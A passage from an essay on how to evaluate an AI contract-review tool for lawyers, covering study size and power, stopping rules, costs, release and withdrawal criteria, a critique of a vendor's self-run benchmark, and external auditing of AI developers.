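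**Size.** As in a reader study, the uncertainty comes from both the experts and the cases. Suppose the true benefit of the AI varies between lawyers with a standard deviation of five points, and the measured difference varies between contracts with a standard deviation of 20. With 24 lawyers and 240 contracts, the standard error is √(5²/24 + 20²/240), or about 1.65 points, and the margin of error is about 3.2. If the AI really helps lawyers find two more problems in every hundred, the study has about an 86% chance of success. If the AI makes no difference to accuracy and only saves time, the chance falls to 45%. A developer who expects the AI only to save time would need about 40 lawyers and 800 contracts for an 80% chance.

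These standard deviations are guesses, which a pilot should replace. The subgroup results will be much less precise. With 60 contracts of each type, the margin of error for one type is at least five points, so the study can detect a serious weakness on that type but not a small one.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. Keeping the same statistical power would then require about 70% more lawyers and contracts. The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that will shape policy or that many products will rely on. For software that a company can switch off the next day, the usual threshold and good monitoring are a better use of the money.

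**Unacceptable errors.** The 240 contracts will contain too few of the worst problems to measure how often the system misses them. A separate test could run the AI alone on 300 contracts that expose the buyer to unlimited liability, and count a contract as a miss if any of the five runs misses the clause. If there were no misses, the rule of three would put the true miss rate below about 1%. Requiring no misses is demanding, because a system that misses one such clause in 200 would fail 78% of the time. To allow one miss and keep the same 1% limit, the developer would need about 475 contracts.

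**Stopping rule.** The halfway check can end the study only if the whole confidence interval already lies below −3 points. It cannot end the study for success, because checking for success both halfway and at the end, each time at the 5% level, would raise the risk of a false success to about 8%. No real deal depends on these reviews, so stopping early for a good result is not urgent.

### What the study would cost

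At the rates in Martin and colleagues' study, 1,440 reviews by junior lawyers would cost about $107,000 and 720 by senior lawyers about $55,000, for a total of $162,000. Those rates are from 2023, and lawyers at large firms charge far more. A company that reviews 2,000 contracts a year would save about $80,000 a year if the system works, so it probably wouldn't pay for the study on its own. A vendor with 100 such customers could recover the cost by charging each $1,620. The vendor should therefore normally pay, or a group of buyers could share the cost and own the results.

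*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of how AI helps people should aim for a rich description of what participants do with it, and that seeking statistical power does not make sense. That reasoning suits a pilot, where watching ten lawyers may reveal that they never open the AI's comments. It is weaker for a release decision, because this study has to inform a "go/no-go" choice, which the paper says such studies do not currently do.

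Testing the AI alone first also saves money, because a developer whose system fails the unlimited-liability test can stop before hiring 24 lawyers.

### What each result would permit

The plan should state in advance what the developer may do after each possible result. The differences below are the share of serious problems found with the AI minus the share found without it.

| Result | What it permits |
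|---|---|
| +4 points (0.8 to 7.2), and reviews are faster | A limited live trial, and a claim that lawyers find more problems with the AI |
| +2 points (−1.2 to 5.2), and reviews are faster | A limited live trial, and a claim that lawyers are faster without a meaningful loss of accuracy |
| 0 points (−3.2 to 3.2) | No release, because the study has not ruled out an unacceptable loss; the developer may run a larger study with new contracts |
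| −7 points (−10.2 to −3.8) | No release, even if lawyers like the system and work faster |
| Success overall, but clearly worse on one type of contract | A live trial on the other types only |
| The AI alone does as well as the lawyers | A shadow deployment on one simple type of contract, but not yet unattended use |
| A missed clause in the test of unlimited liability | No release until a corrected version passes on new contracts |

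A developer whose result is exactly zero will be tempted to add a few dozen contracts and try again. Repeating this until the interval clears the margin would eventually let many bad systems pass, so any extension needs its own plan and must account for the earlier attempt.

### Part three: release, monitoring and withdrawal

| Field | Contract-review example |
|---|---|
| Release | Success in the reader study, then 200 live contracts that a second lawyer checks before anyone signs |
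| Monitoring | Each month a senior lawyer reviews 20 random contracts without seeing the AI's comments |
| Re-testing | After any change of model, prompt or tools, a run on the held-back contracts and the unlimited-liability set |
| Pause | One signed contract with an unacceptable error that the AI introduced or hid |
| Withdrawal | A second such error within a year, or a fall of ten points in the share of problems found |

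Twenty contracts a month provide about 120 serious problems every quarter. If lawyers find 87% of them, the margin of error is at least six points, so a quarterly check can reveal a fall of ten points but will often miss a fall of five. After a year, the monthly reviews also give the company 240 new test contracts, already checked by one senior lawyer, to replace the ones it has used.

Re-testing the AI alone cannot show how lawyers will respond to a wordier version. If the number or length of the comments changes by more than the limit set in the plan, the vendor should repeat the comparison with a small group of lawyers. The buyer's contract should also require the vendor to give notice before replacing the model.

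**The cost of delay.** Testing a good system delays its benefits. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the contract system saves $40 per contract without any loss of accuracy, and a 20% chance that it costs the company $40 per contract because lawyers miss eight more problems in every hundred. A company with 2,000 contracts a year would give up an expected gain of about $21,000 during a four-month study. Without the study, a harmful system might stay in use for three years before anybody noticed, at an expected cost of $48,000. If the study gives the right answer, waiting is worth about $27,000 to each company, and the study pays for itself once seven companies use the system.

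If monitoring exposed a bad system within a year, however, the expected cost of releasing it untested would fall to $16,000, and waiting would no longer be worth the cost. Good monitoring is therefore an argument for earlier release, but only when the harm is visible and money can repair it, so it does not justify exposing patients to an error that could kill them.

Delay also does more harm when the alternative is no help at all. For a small business that would otherwise sign its contracts without reading them, the study should compare using the AI system with signing unread, and it would be quicker because the expected benefit is large. As with a device tested only in remote clinics, the result would not justify selling the system to better-served customers, such as companies with legal departments.

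A buyer can often avoid the delay by giving the system to a randomly chosen half of its lawyers first, as Penda Health did with its clinicians.

### Tests run by the developer and outside auditors

A developer has an interest in the result of its own study. In 2026, Ivo, which sells contract-review software, published a test comparing its product with Claude for Word and one experienced lawyer. Each reviewed 19 real contracts, and three other lawyers graded the work without knowing who had done it. The experienced lawyer scored 4.56 out of 10, Ivo 4.52 and Claude 3.50.

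Blind grading and real contracts are good features of the benchmark. But Ivo's press release called it "independent" and "third-party" while quoting the company's chief executive as saying "We designed this benchmark". Leong's *Independent benchmark study*, on Ivo's blog, also states that the company conducted the research. One lawyer cannot represent the profession, and without a pass mark, it is unclear whether a score below five means good or poor work. Ivo's product had the playbook built into its configuration, while Claude received it in a prompt. Ivo says this is how customers typically use the two products, but a different test designer might have chosen differently.

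Outside auditors could reduce this problem. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

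These auditors' task is to monitor model safety, so they will not necessarily examine whether a model is ready for expert work. The planned controls are partly meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A model could pass such an audit and still miss a third of the serious problems in a contract. But a company could ask the same auditor to check its claims about professional use.

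To do that, an auditor would need much more than the published report.

| What the auditor needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The study plan, with proof of its date | Whether the developer changed the margin or main measure after seeing the results |
| A log of every test, including abandoned ones | Whether the published result is the best of many attempts |
| Versions and settings of the tested and released systems | Whether customers receive the system that passed |
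| Training records | Whether the model had seen the test contracts |
| Raw answers and grades | Whether the published totals are correct |
| Incident reports and interviews with staff | Problems that the study missed or that managers ignored |

The auditor can check a sample of the records instead of repeating the whole study. If a developer had altered 5% of the 1,440 reviews, checking 50 at random against the original files would have a 92% chance of finding at least one altered review. The auditor should also run the system on some contracts of its own, because a developer could keep correct records and still have chosen easy cases.

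*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar access for safety and security audits, including access to model internals, training processes and governance records. It describes four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more private information and covers the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet, so even a well-run audit in 2027 will depend partly on the developer's honesty.

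Companies may reasonably refuse to publish trade secrets or customers' contracts. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer leaves dangerous details out of the public report, gives them to an independent body, and publishes that body's statement alongside the report. The same approach would also work for confidential details.

The problem of payment is harder to solve, because an auditor who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. For contract review, buyers could go further by choosing the auditor themselves and paying from a shared fund that every vendor contributes to.

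An audit also needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues note that a change to a model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. For the contract system, the auditor's statement should name version 4.2, the playbook and the four types of contract. It should lapse when the vendor changes the model, unless the new version passes the re-test in the plan.
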